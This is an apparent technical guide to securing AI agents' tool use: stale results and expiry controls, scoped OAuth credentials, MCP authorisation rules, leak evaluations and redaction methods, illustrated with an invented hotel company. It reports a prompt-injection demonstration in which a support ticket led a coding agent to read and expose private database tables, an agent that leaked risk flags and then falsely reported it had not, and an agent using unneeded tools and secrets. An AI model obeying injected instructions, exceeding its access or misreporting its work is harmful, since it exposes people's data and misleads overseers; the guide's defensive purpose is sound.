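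### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

A search may also return only the old version. The model then has no newer text to compare it with, though it may have learned the right answer in training.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used dated official sources to collect 317 questions whose correct answers had reversed, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies (*Stale-Document Poisoning*). They first asked each model the questions without any documents. For the questions it got right, they then added one outdated document, which reflected real guidance that had once been valid, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

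On the medical questions, an outdated document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were vulnerable too, and in a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. Telling a model to trust tool results over memory makes sense for an exchange rate, but it increases the harm from an outdated web page.

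The researchers next tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the reversals, they showed models the same document and question with two different current dates, one from before the guidance changed and one from after. A model that used the dates properly would switch answers. Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also gave the date on which the guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Smaller models improved much less.

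This result is compatible with Murshed's. When the context contains both versions of a fact with their dates, the model only has to pick the later one. When it contains only the old version, the date shows how old that version is but not whether it has been replaced, which an expiry date does show.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the context by ranking search results partly by date. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

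### Knowing when to call the tool again

An agent also has to decide whether results already in its context are still good enough to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested this decision with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from facts about planets to stock prices. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

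The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different amounts of time before the last question. In scenarios such as checking hotel rooms, the gaps averaged three minutes, three hours and three days. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions where the judges showed a clear preference.

A model's score was the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always called the tool would score 50%, the same as guessing. Of the 18 models tested, the best scored just over 55% without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

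Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the researchers compared time gaps of similar length. The models may have been using the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

Adding a short reminder about elapsed time to the prompt had little or no effect. Stating the elapsed time helped only a few models, by at most four points. Detailed rules with examples substantially helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but not most others. Training helped more. Five small open models improved greatly after Cheng and colleagues trained them on people's preferences. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

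Showing a result's age also gave only weak protection in a test on a 2026 model. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied replay, in which a genuine tool result from one task reappears in another, for example because of a faulty cache. In the paper's freshness test, a GPT-5.5 agent had to check the approval for one file and then share that file, but it received an earlier approval for a different file. The researchers varied how old this approval was and whether the agent could see information about its age, with ten trials in each of six settings.

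The agent shared the wrong file every time in five of the settings. It held back only when the approval was very old and its age was visible, and then in just four of ten trials. This test did not isolate staleness, because the approval was for the wrong file as well as old, and its age appeared as a label such as "high_stale" rather than in hours. A more direct warning worked better in a related test, where telling the agent that the earlier approval had been revoked reduced errors from 100% to 20%.

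Zhi and colleagues also tested approvals that were for the right file but had become invalid since the agent obtained them. The old approvals contained no sign of the later change. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and agent software, every trial ended in an error. The eight models included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the problem is not limited to older models.

### Changes after the decision

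Even a perfectly fresh result can be out of date by the time the agent's decision takes effect. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, extend the formula to cover this. If a result has age t when the agent decides, and a further time g passes before the action, the chance that the result still holds is:

exp(−r(t + g))

A fresh read reduces t to zero but does not affect g. If a value changes once a day, the chance that it still holds after a six-hour wait is at most 78%. If the decision depends on two such values that change independently, like the exchange rate and the room's availability, the chance that both still hold is at most 61%.

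Shortening the wait helps, and so does passing on news that arrives during it. Passing on the news can be difficult because it may not mention the decision directly. In one case invented by Merimi and colleagues, an assistant picks a restaurant at lunchtime for that evening. A later notice announces a power cut but names only the electrical substation that supplies the restaurant's district.

In the hardest set of 128 decisions, half needed to change because of a later notice. A search based on the text of each decision delivered 62% of the important notices. The share rose to 92% when the search also used a short list of events that would spoil the plan, which a model wrote at the time of the decision. Once an important notice arrived, models changed the decision in 91% to 100% of cases.

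Weaker models also changed plans unnecessarily. When the researchers supplied notices of disruptions that would end before the plans began, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all. The notices were short and unambiguous, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work with real news.

### Controls

These studies suggest that software should enforce limits on age wherever it can. The controls differ in how much they still leave to the model:

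| Control | What software does | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source and time in every result | Adds the information | Taking it into account |
| TTL based on the rate of change | Refreshes or discards expired copies | Calling the tool again instead of reusing a result in the context |
| Fresh read before a consequential action | Repeats the read and blocks the action if the value has changed | Correcting the answer after a block |
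| Version check | Rejects an action based on an old version | Correcting the answer after a rejection |
| Refusal when the age is unknown | Withholds the value or blocks the action | Explaining the problem to the user |

For the hotel company, a result from `get_exchange_rate` could look like this:

```json
{
  "pair": "EUR/JPY",
  "rate": 170.00,
  "source": "Example Rates",
  "source_time": "2026-12-07T08:55:00Z",
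  "fetched_at": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
  "version": "48213"
}
```

Software should calculate the rate's age from `source_time`, because if a cache supplied the rate, `fetched_at` might be a second ago while the rate is a day old. The `valid_until` field gives the model an explicit expiry time, which worked much better than dates alone in Ahmed and colleagues' tests on large models. The model may still ignore this field, so code should check it as well.

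To set the TTL, the company can record how often a refresh finds a meaningful change and use that to estimate r. This estimate will be too low if several changes happen between refreshes. The right TTL also depends on how the data is used. A six-hour-old rate may be good enough for a rough idea of the price, but not for a binding quote.

A TTL on the cache does not remove an expired result from the agent's context. The host assembles the context before each step, so it could replace an expired result with a note that the agent must call the tool again. None of the studies above tested this, but it would avoid relying on the model's sense of time. Developers often can't control the age of the index when another company runs the search engine. Some operators also limit browsing to cached pages to protect against data theft, and this restriction makes stale answers more likely.

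A fresh read before a consequential action works only if the code knows which data the action relies on. That is hard to tell from the text of an email. The hotel company could instead give the agent a `send_quote` tool that works as follows:

1. The agent supplies the room, the price and the version of the exchange rate it used.
2. The code reads the rate again directly from the provider, bypassing the cache.
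3. If the rate has moved by more than the company allows, the code refuses to send the quote and returns the new rate.
4. Otherwise, the code sends the quote with a time limit, during which the hotel will honour the price.

The time limit deals with changes after the hotel sends the quote. The hotel accepts the risk that the rate will change, and the guest doesn't receive a price that later turns out to be wrong.

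A version check catches changes to the data in the short time between the fresh read and the action. The system that carries out the action compares the version the agent used with the current one and refuses the action if they differ. The check suits data the company controls, such as room availability in its booking system. An outside rate provider may not offer versions or hold a rate while the agent acts.

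Zhi and colleagues tested a similar check and two other methods. The first of these gave each result a ticket that the agent could use for only one action, and the second matched each result to the call that had requested it. In tests with GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, each of the three methods prevented all the errors from replayed results without blocking legitimate actions. A version check would also catch the hotel's stale rate, but matching results to calls would not, because the 09:00 result did answer the agent's own 09:00 call.

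The strictest control is to refuse data of unknown age. This would make web search almost useless if it applied to every page without a reliable date, so it makes more sense to apply it to actions. The agent can tell a guest that an undated page lists the museum's opening time as 10:00 and suggest checking, but the code should not let it buy non-refundable tickets based on that page.

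## Private data: limiting what a tool may read

An agent can't leak data it never read, so the controls on a private-data tool start with limits on what the tool may read. Approving outgoing messages is not enough. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise*, gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad one, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records, and the records may still leak by another route.

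An entitlement is everything a user or credential is permitted to reach. Scoped authorisation is usually much narrower, because it limits permission to specific data, operations, purpose and time. For example, a receptionist at the Harbour may be entitled to open the profile of anyone who has ever stayed there, but an agent emailing one guest the check-in instructions needs only that guest's name and email address, once.

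### Three ways to give a tool authority

The company could let `read_guest_profile` work under a shared service account, under the receptionist's own rights, or under a short-lived credential for one task:

| Authority | What a mistaken or manipulated agent could read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Every profile the account can open, whoever is asking | Users can get data through the agent that they couldn't open themselves |
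| The user's full rights | Every profile the receptionist may open | The rights fit a whole job, not one request |
| Task credential | One guest's name and email address, for ten minutes | More to build, and the agent gets stuck if the task needs more |

A shared service account is the easiest to set up, because the tool logs in the same way for everyone. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) explains that when a company's agent runs under broad enterprise credentials, an employee without access to a code repository can get its contents by asking the agent. An attacker who takes over that employee's account can do the same. If the shared account also covers several hotels, keeping one customer's data from another is a separate problem.

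Giving the agent the same rights as its user, which developers call acting on behalf of the user, closes this gap. But a receptionist's rights are broad, because nobody knows which guests will turn up at the desk. A receptionist opens profiles one at a time and would probably notice after opening a thousand. An agent can read a thousand in a few minutes. If a stranger tricks it by email into collecting passport numbers, the receptionist's rights permit every read.

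A task credential removes most of that excess. Goel lists the drawbacks of narrow tokens: someone has to run the system that issues them, they can complicate work, and they give the agent less freedom than a standing identity of its own would.

An agent also can't borrow a user's rights when no user is signed in. If a guest's email arrives at 3 am and no receptionist is signed in, the agent has to act under its own identity. Code could still limit the task to the booking that matches the sender's address. People can forge sender addresses, so the agent should reply only to the address already on file.

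### From sign-in to revocation

OpenAI's guide recommends task credentials and outlines how to issue them. Most of the process comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, which the program sends with each request. A scope is a short string in the token that names a kind of access, such as `guest_profile:read`.

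Here is how it could work when a receptionist opens a booking and asks the agent to email that guest the check-in instructions.

**Sign-in.** The receptionist signs in through the company's identity provider, which verifies staff identities. The agent's software proves its own identity separately. OpenAI advises against giving agents passwords, API keys or other credentials that are long-lived or shared between agents.

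For this task, the support application obtains a token that identifies the receptionist, the agent, the purpose and the guest. The application takes the guest's identifier from the booking on the screen, not from the model.

**Exchange.** Before the first call to `read_guest_profile`, the application sends the task token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one that only the profile server will accept. OAuth has a standard request for this, called token exchange. The authorisation server applies the company's policy and may grant less than the application asked for. The result, somewhat simplified, could look like this:

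```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotels.example",
  "aud": "https://profiles.hotels.example/mcp",
  "sub": "receptionist-17",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "guest_profile:read",
  "exp": "2026-12-11T10:10:00Z",
  "task": {
    "id": "task-881",
    "purpose": "send_checkin_instructions",
    "guest_id": "G-2041",
    "fields": ["name", "email"]
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorisation server, `aud` the server that may accept the token, `sub` the person, and `act` the agent working for that person. These fields are standard, but the company invented the `task` block, which has no effect unless the profile server's code checks it.

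**Check at the resource.** The model asks for a guest's profile, and the application attaches the token, which the model never sees. The profile server then does the following:

1. It verifies the token's signature and issuer.
2. It confirms that the token is meant for this server and has not expired.
3. It confirms that the scope covers reading profiles.
4. It compares the guest in the model's request with `G-2041` and refuses if they differ.
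5. It fetches the name and email address, and nothing else.

The fourth check stops the agent from opening the wrong profile, even if the model confuses two guests called Tanaka or follows an instruction hidden in an email. The fifth keeps the passport number out of the model's context.

**Expiry.** At 10:10 the token stops working, so a copy that someone finds in a log the next day is useless.

**Revocation.** If something goes wrong earlier, the company cancels the task token to prevent further exchanges. It must also deal with any narrower tokens the authorisation server has already issued.

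### Why the check sits outside the model

*Secure agent tool usage*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for agent developers, puts relying only on instructions such as "Only open the profile of the guest you are helping" at the lowest of its five maturity levels. At level 1, agents have blanket access to the available tools and use their own reasoning to decide what is allowed. At level 2, each agent has its own identity with limited permissions. By level 4, software outside the agent's reasoning checks every call against a written policy and refuses any call that no rule permits.

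An instruction can fail because the model enforcing it also reads the attacker's text, which can mislead it, as Ye and colleagues' experiments showed. That text can't change the result when ordinary code compares two identifiers. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* likewise describes tight limits on data and tools as deterministic controls, meaning they always give the same result for the same input.

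AWS also warns developers against checking only the values that users type. The model writes most of a tool's arguments, and they can be wrong or carry an attack. AWS recommends passing on the identities of both the agent and the original user, so that the policy can account for who made the request.

Companies with many servers often put a gateway in front of them to apply the same rules to all of them. According to Model Context Protocol, each request over the web in MCP's July 2026 version now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without opening the message body. The guest's identifier is normally in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can block `read_guest_profile` altogether but can't tell one guest from another. The profile server therefore still needs its own check.

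Neither check can ensure that the agent uses the data only for the stated purpose. Code can refuse a token whose stated purpose doesn't justify the data, but the token doesn't control what the agent does with the guest's email address after receiving it.

### What MCP requires

MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation rules, and each of the four later versions added or changed them (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, but servers from the first year may still follow older rules.

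Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server on the web that supports authorisation should follow the specification. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the host program should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings the computer passes to a program when it starts.

On the web, a client that calls a protected server without a token gets back a 401 error, which tells it where to find the server's details, including its authorisation server. The error should also list the scopes the client needs. The user approves the access in a browser, the client receives a token, and it must then send that token with every request. The main rules that limit what a token can do come from the same specification and from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

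| Rule | Strength | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The client states which server it wants the token for | Must | A token that works on several services |
| The server rejects tokens meant for other servers | Must | Reuse of a token from elsewhere |
| The server does not forward the client's token to services behind it | Must | A service that mistakes the server's requests for the client's |
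| The client checks the issuer's name, if the response includes one | Must | A hostile authorisation server that collects another's codes |
| The client requests only the scopes it needs | Should | Excess access from the start |
| Tokens are short-lived | Should | Long use of a stolen token |

These rules tie a token to a server, but not to a task or a guest. A token with the scope `guest_profile:read` could satisfy all of them and still open every profile at the Harbour. The specification tells servers to keep data from unauthorised parties, but each server's developer has to work out how. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

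Model Context Protocol has a fallback that tends to widen access. If the server's error message doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes matter, and that the user and the authorisation server can still decide which to grant. It also tells servers to advertise only a minimal set, which makes the fallback safe if they comply.

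The other convenience is step-up authorisation. When a token lacks a scope, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token that covers the old scopes plus the new one. The client keeps the permissions it still needs, but an agent that reads a profile, then the reservations, then the mailbox can end up with access to all three. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants and a new review of the task after each approved expansion. A company can combine step-up authorisation with these limits by issuing a new task token for each request from the receptionist, so that permissions don't accumulate from one request to the next.

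### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an over-broad credential can let an attacker read private data. In its test, the coding assistant Cursor had access to a Supabase-hosted database through Supabase's MCP server. An attacker posing as a customer wrote instructions into a support ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent followed those instructions, read private data from elsewhere in the database, and wrote it into the ticket conversation, where the attacker could see it.

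The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user may read. But the agent connected with a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses those limits, as Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a security vendor's analysis, adds that human support staff in the same set-up had a role that let them read and answer tickets but gave them no rights to the sensitive tables. If the agent had used that role, the injected instructions would still have reached the model, but the database would have blocked access to those tables.

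Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It also acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. This is compatible with Willison's account because the database applied its rules correctly, and those rules exempted the credential.

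The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to spot dangerous text. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company mainly advised never connecting an agent to production data, and using a development database or anonymised copies instead. That works for a developer building an application, but the hotel company's agent has to answer questions about real guests, so the hotel company has to narrow what the agent's credential can read.

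Supabase recommends two settings, one that blocks changes and one that limits the server to a single project. Without the second, the server can reach every project in the organisation. Blocking changes would have stopped the agent from writing into the ticket, but the agent would still have read the private tables and could have sent the data out through another tool.

There is little evidence on how often agents have more authority than they need. Goel ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI has since superseded. In a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent also had a tool that could run any command, and used it in 4 of 10 runs. In a separate test with secrets stored in the environment, the agent accessed them in all 10 runs. Local MCP servers take their credentials from the environment, so this is a reason for caution if the agent can also run commands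 there. The experiment does not show how many tools in actual use are over-privileged.

### Limits of scoped authorisation

Many existing services don't offer narrow enough scopes. Supabase's documentation tells developers who register a client by hand to grant write access to every available scope, and says finer scopes will come later. Mail is a milder case. Dhamsania cites Microsoft's warning against granting full mailbox access where read-only access would do, but a read-only scope may still cover every message in the mailbox. The hotel company can work around this by running its own server, which holds the broad credential and applies narrower rules to each request, but a bug in that server could expose everything the credential can reach.

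Consent screens are a weak safeguard because people tire of them. Carleton (2026) reports in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that repeated prompts are among the biggest complaints about MCP. Model Context Protocol notes that users decline requests with too many scopes. Others may click through without reading, and Supabase expects the same fatigue even among developers who approve each tool call. An MCP extension that became stable in June 2026 lets a company grant access centrally, so that staff find their servers connected when they first log in. This removes the prompts but leaves the choice to an administrator, who can decide which servers receptionists should have but can't predict which guest a receptionist will ask about.

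The data a task will need is sometimes not known at the start. The guest may reply to the check-in email and ask for "the same room as last time", and the agent then needs the record of past stays. Shavit's audit had the same problem, since plans written in advance often blocked legitimate calls. OpenAI advises pausing the task and asking for approval instead of quietly broadening access. For the hotels, code could automatically approve access to past stays, because they concern the same guest, but ask the receptionist before releasing a passport number.

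Pausing works only if the software supports it. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report from February 2026, describes a Cursor user having to log out completely and consent again whenever a tool needed a new scope. People who face that every day have a good reason to grant every scope at the start.

Tokens can also remain valid after the task ends. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time can't detect that it has been revoked. The server could check every token with the authorisation server on every call, but that takes time and makes each read depend on one more system. Dhamsania also warns against servers that load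 a credential at startup and keep it in memory, where nobody can effectively revoke it. With a ten-minute token, the worst case is ten more minutes of access to one guest's name and email address.

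## Private data: leaks during ordinary work, and redaction

An agent can pass private data to the wrong people even when it has the right permissions and no attacker is misleading it. The hotel agent may need a guest's notes to book a taxi for the right time, but the taxi firm doesn't need to know that the guest is in town for surgery.

### Twelve routine tasks

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea measured how often agents leak private data during ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and writing public help pages. The sensitive data was among the files and records the agents had to read, and nobody had planted instructions for them to find.

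Each institute contributed six tasks, built its own test environment and ran all 12 tasks in it. The three agents, A, B and C, ran on large models that the researchers do not name. Every agent attempted every task ten times in each environment, which makes 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the results.

The researchers sorted the failures into five types. The hotel examples here are invented:

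| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example at the Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Data awareness | The agent mishandles data that is sensitive wherever it appears | It copies a passport number into a shift handover note |
| Audience awareness | The agent gives information to the wrong people | It sends a guest the staff's private remarks about that guest |
| Policy compliance | The agent breaks an explicit rule | It tells a caller who is staying, which hotel policy forbids |
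| Data minimisation | The agent fetches, keeps or passes on more than the task needs | It fetches ten years of stays to answer a question about tonight |
| Access-boundary awareness | The agent uses tools or records outside the task | It searches the mailbox when the question concerns only a booking |

Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent can leak data while completing a task, or leak nothing only because it stopped before reaching the step where a leak could happen. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes/no criteria, such as whether an email to outsiders contained internal notes. If the agent never sent the email, the researchers left that criterion out of the safety score. They also reported how many criteria they excluded this way, so that readers could tell an untested agent from a safe one.

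These are the results for all 12 tasks together:

| Agent | Test environment | Fully correct runs | Fully safe runs | Both | Safety criteria that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 54.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| B | Singapore | 66.1% | 80.9% | 47.8% | 1.0% |
| C | Singapore | 57.1% | 46.4% | 21.4% | 2.5% |
| A | Korea | 55.8% | 48.7% | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| B | Korea | 50.8% | 77.5% | 33.3% | 7.2% |
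| C | Korea | 46.7% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 13.3% |

The Singapore figures omit 17 runs that reached a limit on their length.

Agent B did best, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake or a leak. About one in five runs by Agents A and C was fully correct and safe. Most runs failed narrowly, since every agent met at least 80% of the applicable safety criteria in each set of tasks, but one disclosed password is enough to cause harm.

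On Singapore's six tasks, agent B was fully correct in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's. The exact percentages evidently depend on how the testers built the tools, although B was the safest agent in both environments. Agent C's safety score in Korea's environment is based on the least evidence, because 19.1% of the safety criteria for its runs on Korea's own tasks never applied.

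The automated grading seems reliable. When people checked a sample of the runs, they agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent isn't allowed to share. In all of Singapore's runs, agents A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion, while agent B never broke a safety criterion. The researchers told the simulated customer to be pushy, so this task is closer to manipulation than the others, but real customers can also be pushy.

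In one refund task, the customer's record carried internal risk flags, which meant a supervisor had to review the case. The agent stated the rule against revealing those flags in its reasoning, but then sent the customer a message that listed the risk level ("critical"), the watchlist status and the staff's concerns about earlier refunds. Afterwards it reported that it had revealed none of this, so a company that relied on the agent's account would have missed the leak.

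The agent needed to be told that the case required a supervisor, but not why, so blocking it from all risk information would not have solved the problem.

### Asking for less data

Data minimisation means reading, keeping and passing on only what the task needs. For the refund, the server could have applied the company's policy itself and returned `"refund_route": "supervisor"` without the flags or the notes.

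The hotel company can design its own tools this way. If the front desk asks whether a guest's passport details are on file, `read_guest_profile` can return yes or no instead of the number. The developer can also set a fixed list of fields for each purpose. The task credential for check-in instructions did this with the guest's name and email address. Code that applies such a list doesn't have to recognise sensitive text.

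Free text is harder to redact. A guest's arrival time and passport number may share a sentence in the notes, so the server has to identify the private part before it can return the rest.

### Trimming what outside tools receive

A tool call's arguments can reveal as much as its result. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details. With an ordinary prompt, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included at least one sensitive detail that the tool did not need. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may share less, but even 36% is too high to rely on prompting alone.

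Li and Xu therefore put software between the agent and its tools. It handles each call in four steps:

1. It looks for sensitive items in the arguments.
2. It calculates the call's privacy cost.
3. It uses the tool's schema and some rules about common kinds of tool to decide which items the tool needs.
4. It removes the other items, makes them more general, replaces them with made-up values or shortens them.

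The privacy cost is the sum, over all the sensitive items in the call, of:

S × E × N

S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the tool's exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

Suppose a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends an outside weather service "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center" and the full address. The hospital's name scores 4 because it suggests a diagnosis, and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. The software replaces all of it with "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast, and the total falls to zero.

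Across 307 calls generated by live models, this rewriting reduced the average privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude Sonnet. Every rewritten call fitted the schema and kept the fields marked as necessary, but this doesn't guarantee a useful result. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against mock tools, 16 gave equivalent results, and in the other four the software had removed an address that a maps tool needed.

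The reductions also cover only the items that the software detected. Its basic version detected 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a trained name detector raised this to 73.9%.

The hotel company would need one of the optional features for `send_email`, because the basic version removes nothing from a necessary field, such as an email's body. Li and Xu's extension uses a model to check whether the task needs each sensitive item, which adds about 0.8 seconds to a call.

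### Three places to redact

Output redaction removes or masks sensitive values in a tool's result or an agent's output before software passes it on. It covers the sensitive values that remain after minimisation, and a company can apply it at three points.

Redacting private data between the tool and the model gives the most protection, because neither the model nor the company that runs it receives the data. But the agent can't use the redacted data.

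Redaction just before an outward action also covers text the agent wrote itself, such as a summary. The recipient is set by then, so the code can allow a guest's phone number in an email to that guest and block it in an email to a taxi firm. It can also compare the recipient's address with the one on file, which is useful because agents in the joint evaluation sometimes guessed a colleague's email address instead of looking it up. Chat replies need the same redaction, because the refund agent leaked the risk flags in one.

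Redacting private data before logging protects it only from people who read the logs. By then the model has already received the data, and the wrong recipient may have too. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises companies to redact before the model call as well as before logging.

### One guest record, four methods

Suppose the agent has to email a guest about a late check-in, and the profile server returns this record:

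```json
{
  "name": "Yuki Tanaka",
  "email": "yuki.tanaka@example.com",
  "passport_no": "TK4829157",
  "notes": "Arriving 23:30 with my sister Emi Sato (passport TR 770 4412, phone +81 90 5550 0142). I'm having surgery at the eye clinic on Saturday."
}
```

| Method | How it works | What it finds here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking by field name | Code removes or masks the listed fields | `passport_no` | Everything in `notes` |
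| Pattern matching | Code searches for text with a known shape | The email address, the phone number and Yuki's passport number | The sister's name |
| Trained detector | A model marks text that looks personal in context | Probably the sister's name as well | Probably the surgery |
| Reversible placeholders | Code replaces each value found and stores the original | Whatever the chosen detection method finds | Whatever that method misses |

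Masking by field name is the most dependable method if people put data in the right fields. How well pattern matching works depends on how each pattern is written. A pattern that matches nine unbroken characters would find Yuki's passport number but not Emi's, which contains spaces.

Yashwant and colleagues add a simple rule for names. The application already has the name of the person whose profile it opened, so code can search the whole text for "Yuki" and "Tanaka" without a trained detector. The rule doesn't help with Emi, because the system has no record of her.

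If the company combines these methods and they all work, the model receives:

```json
{
  "name": "[PERSON_1]",
  "email": "[EMAIL_1]",
  "notes": "Arriving 23:30 with my sister [PERSON_2] (passport [PASSPORT_1], phone [PHONE_1]). I'm having surgery at the eye clinic on Saturday."
}
```

The numbers let the model distinguish the guest from the sister, which it could not do if both names were replaced with "[REDACTED]". The agent can write to `[EMAIL_1]` and begin "Dear [PERSON_1]", and the application puts the real values back just before it sends the email.

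Restoring redacted values needs its own check. If the agent mistakenly wrote `[PASSPORT_1]` in an email to a taxi firm, software that restored every placeholder would send the firm the real number. The software should restore only the values that the recipient may have. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a related check for agents that work with files and code. It restores a value only if the placeholder belongs to the current session, has the expected type and stays within the permitted scope. The check rejected all 64 invalid requests that the researchers constructed, but missed one of 24 cases in a harder test.

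Models also sometimes change placeholders or leave them out. The software in *PromptGraph* (2026) does not restore a placeholder that the model has rewritten or invented. This avoids revealing the wrong value, but a guest could receive an email addressed to "[PERSON 1]".

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) restored at least 99% of placeholders in English answers but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian answers. Russian surnames change their endings with grammatical case, and the software often chose a wrong form.

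### How much detectors miss

If a detector finds 98% of sensitive values and the hotel company's tools return 10,000 such values in a month, the detector misses 200 of them.

The misses spread across many documents. If a document contains 30 sensitive values and the detector misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A figure of 98% is realistic only under good conditions. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report it for a small detector that anyone can download and run, but on medical and legal questions the same detector found 79.5%. At that rate it would miss 2,050 of the 10,000 values. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the detector independently on other kinds of text. The table compares these results with Yashwant and colleagues' test on 100 synthetic résumés:

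| Method and text | Share of sensitive data found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector, general synthetic text | 98.0% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| OpenAI's detector, medical and legal questions | 79.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| OpenAI's detector, English customer support | 84.1% | Uppala |
| OpenAI's detector, English financial text | 49.0% | Uppala |
| Patterns and the known-name rule, résumés | 88.9% | Yashwant and colleagues |
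| The same with a trained name detector, résumés | 100% | Yashwant and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable. De Bourcy and colleagues counted tokens, so a half-masked address earned partial credit. Uppala required the detector to mark the exact start and end of each value, so masking one word too many counted as a miss. The real protection was probably better than Uppala's rows suggest.

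The perfect score on résumés is weak evidence of how well redaction works on real text, because all the résumés had the same layout and their referees came from a list of five names. Yashwant and colleagues expect some misses on real text. Their more useful finding is that, without a trained detector, patterns and the known-name rule missed all 100 referees' names and nothing else. The fastest version with a trained detector took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, against roughly nine seconds for a typical model call, so speed is no reason to leave the detector out.

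OpenAI's detector finds more private data when the preceding words identify it. It found 91.9% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home number is", but 31.8% of those that stood alone. For addresses, it found 41.4% and 21.4%. Tool results often contain bare values, so a company should test a detector on its own tools' output. The company may also be able to improve the detector with further training. Training on a tenth of the available medical and legal examples raised the share found from 79.5% to 96.0%.

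Beskorovainyi measured the effect of long documents directly. The UK English test documents contained about 26 sensitive values each, and the best existing tool left at least one whole value visible in 58% of them. The formula gives roughly the same rate for a detector that finds 97% of values. Beskorovainyi's own software left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the documents, but the program that generated these documents also generated the ones used to develop the software, which has not been tested on real documents.

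Larger models don't remove the problem. *REDACT* (2026) covers 25 languages, and the best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 means the model found everything and marked nothing else. In Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues' *RedactionBench* (2026), which uses 200 varied documents, the best models averaged 0.71 on a similar scale. De Bourcy and colleagues describe their own detector as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and these results give no reason to treat any other detector as a guarantee.

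### Facts that remain after redaction

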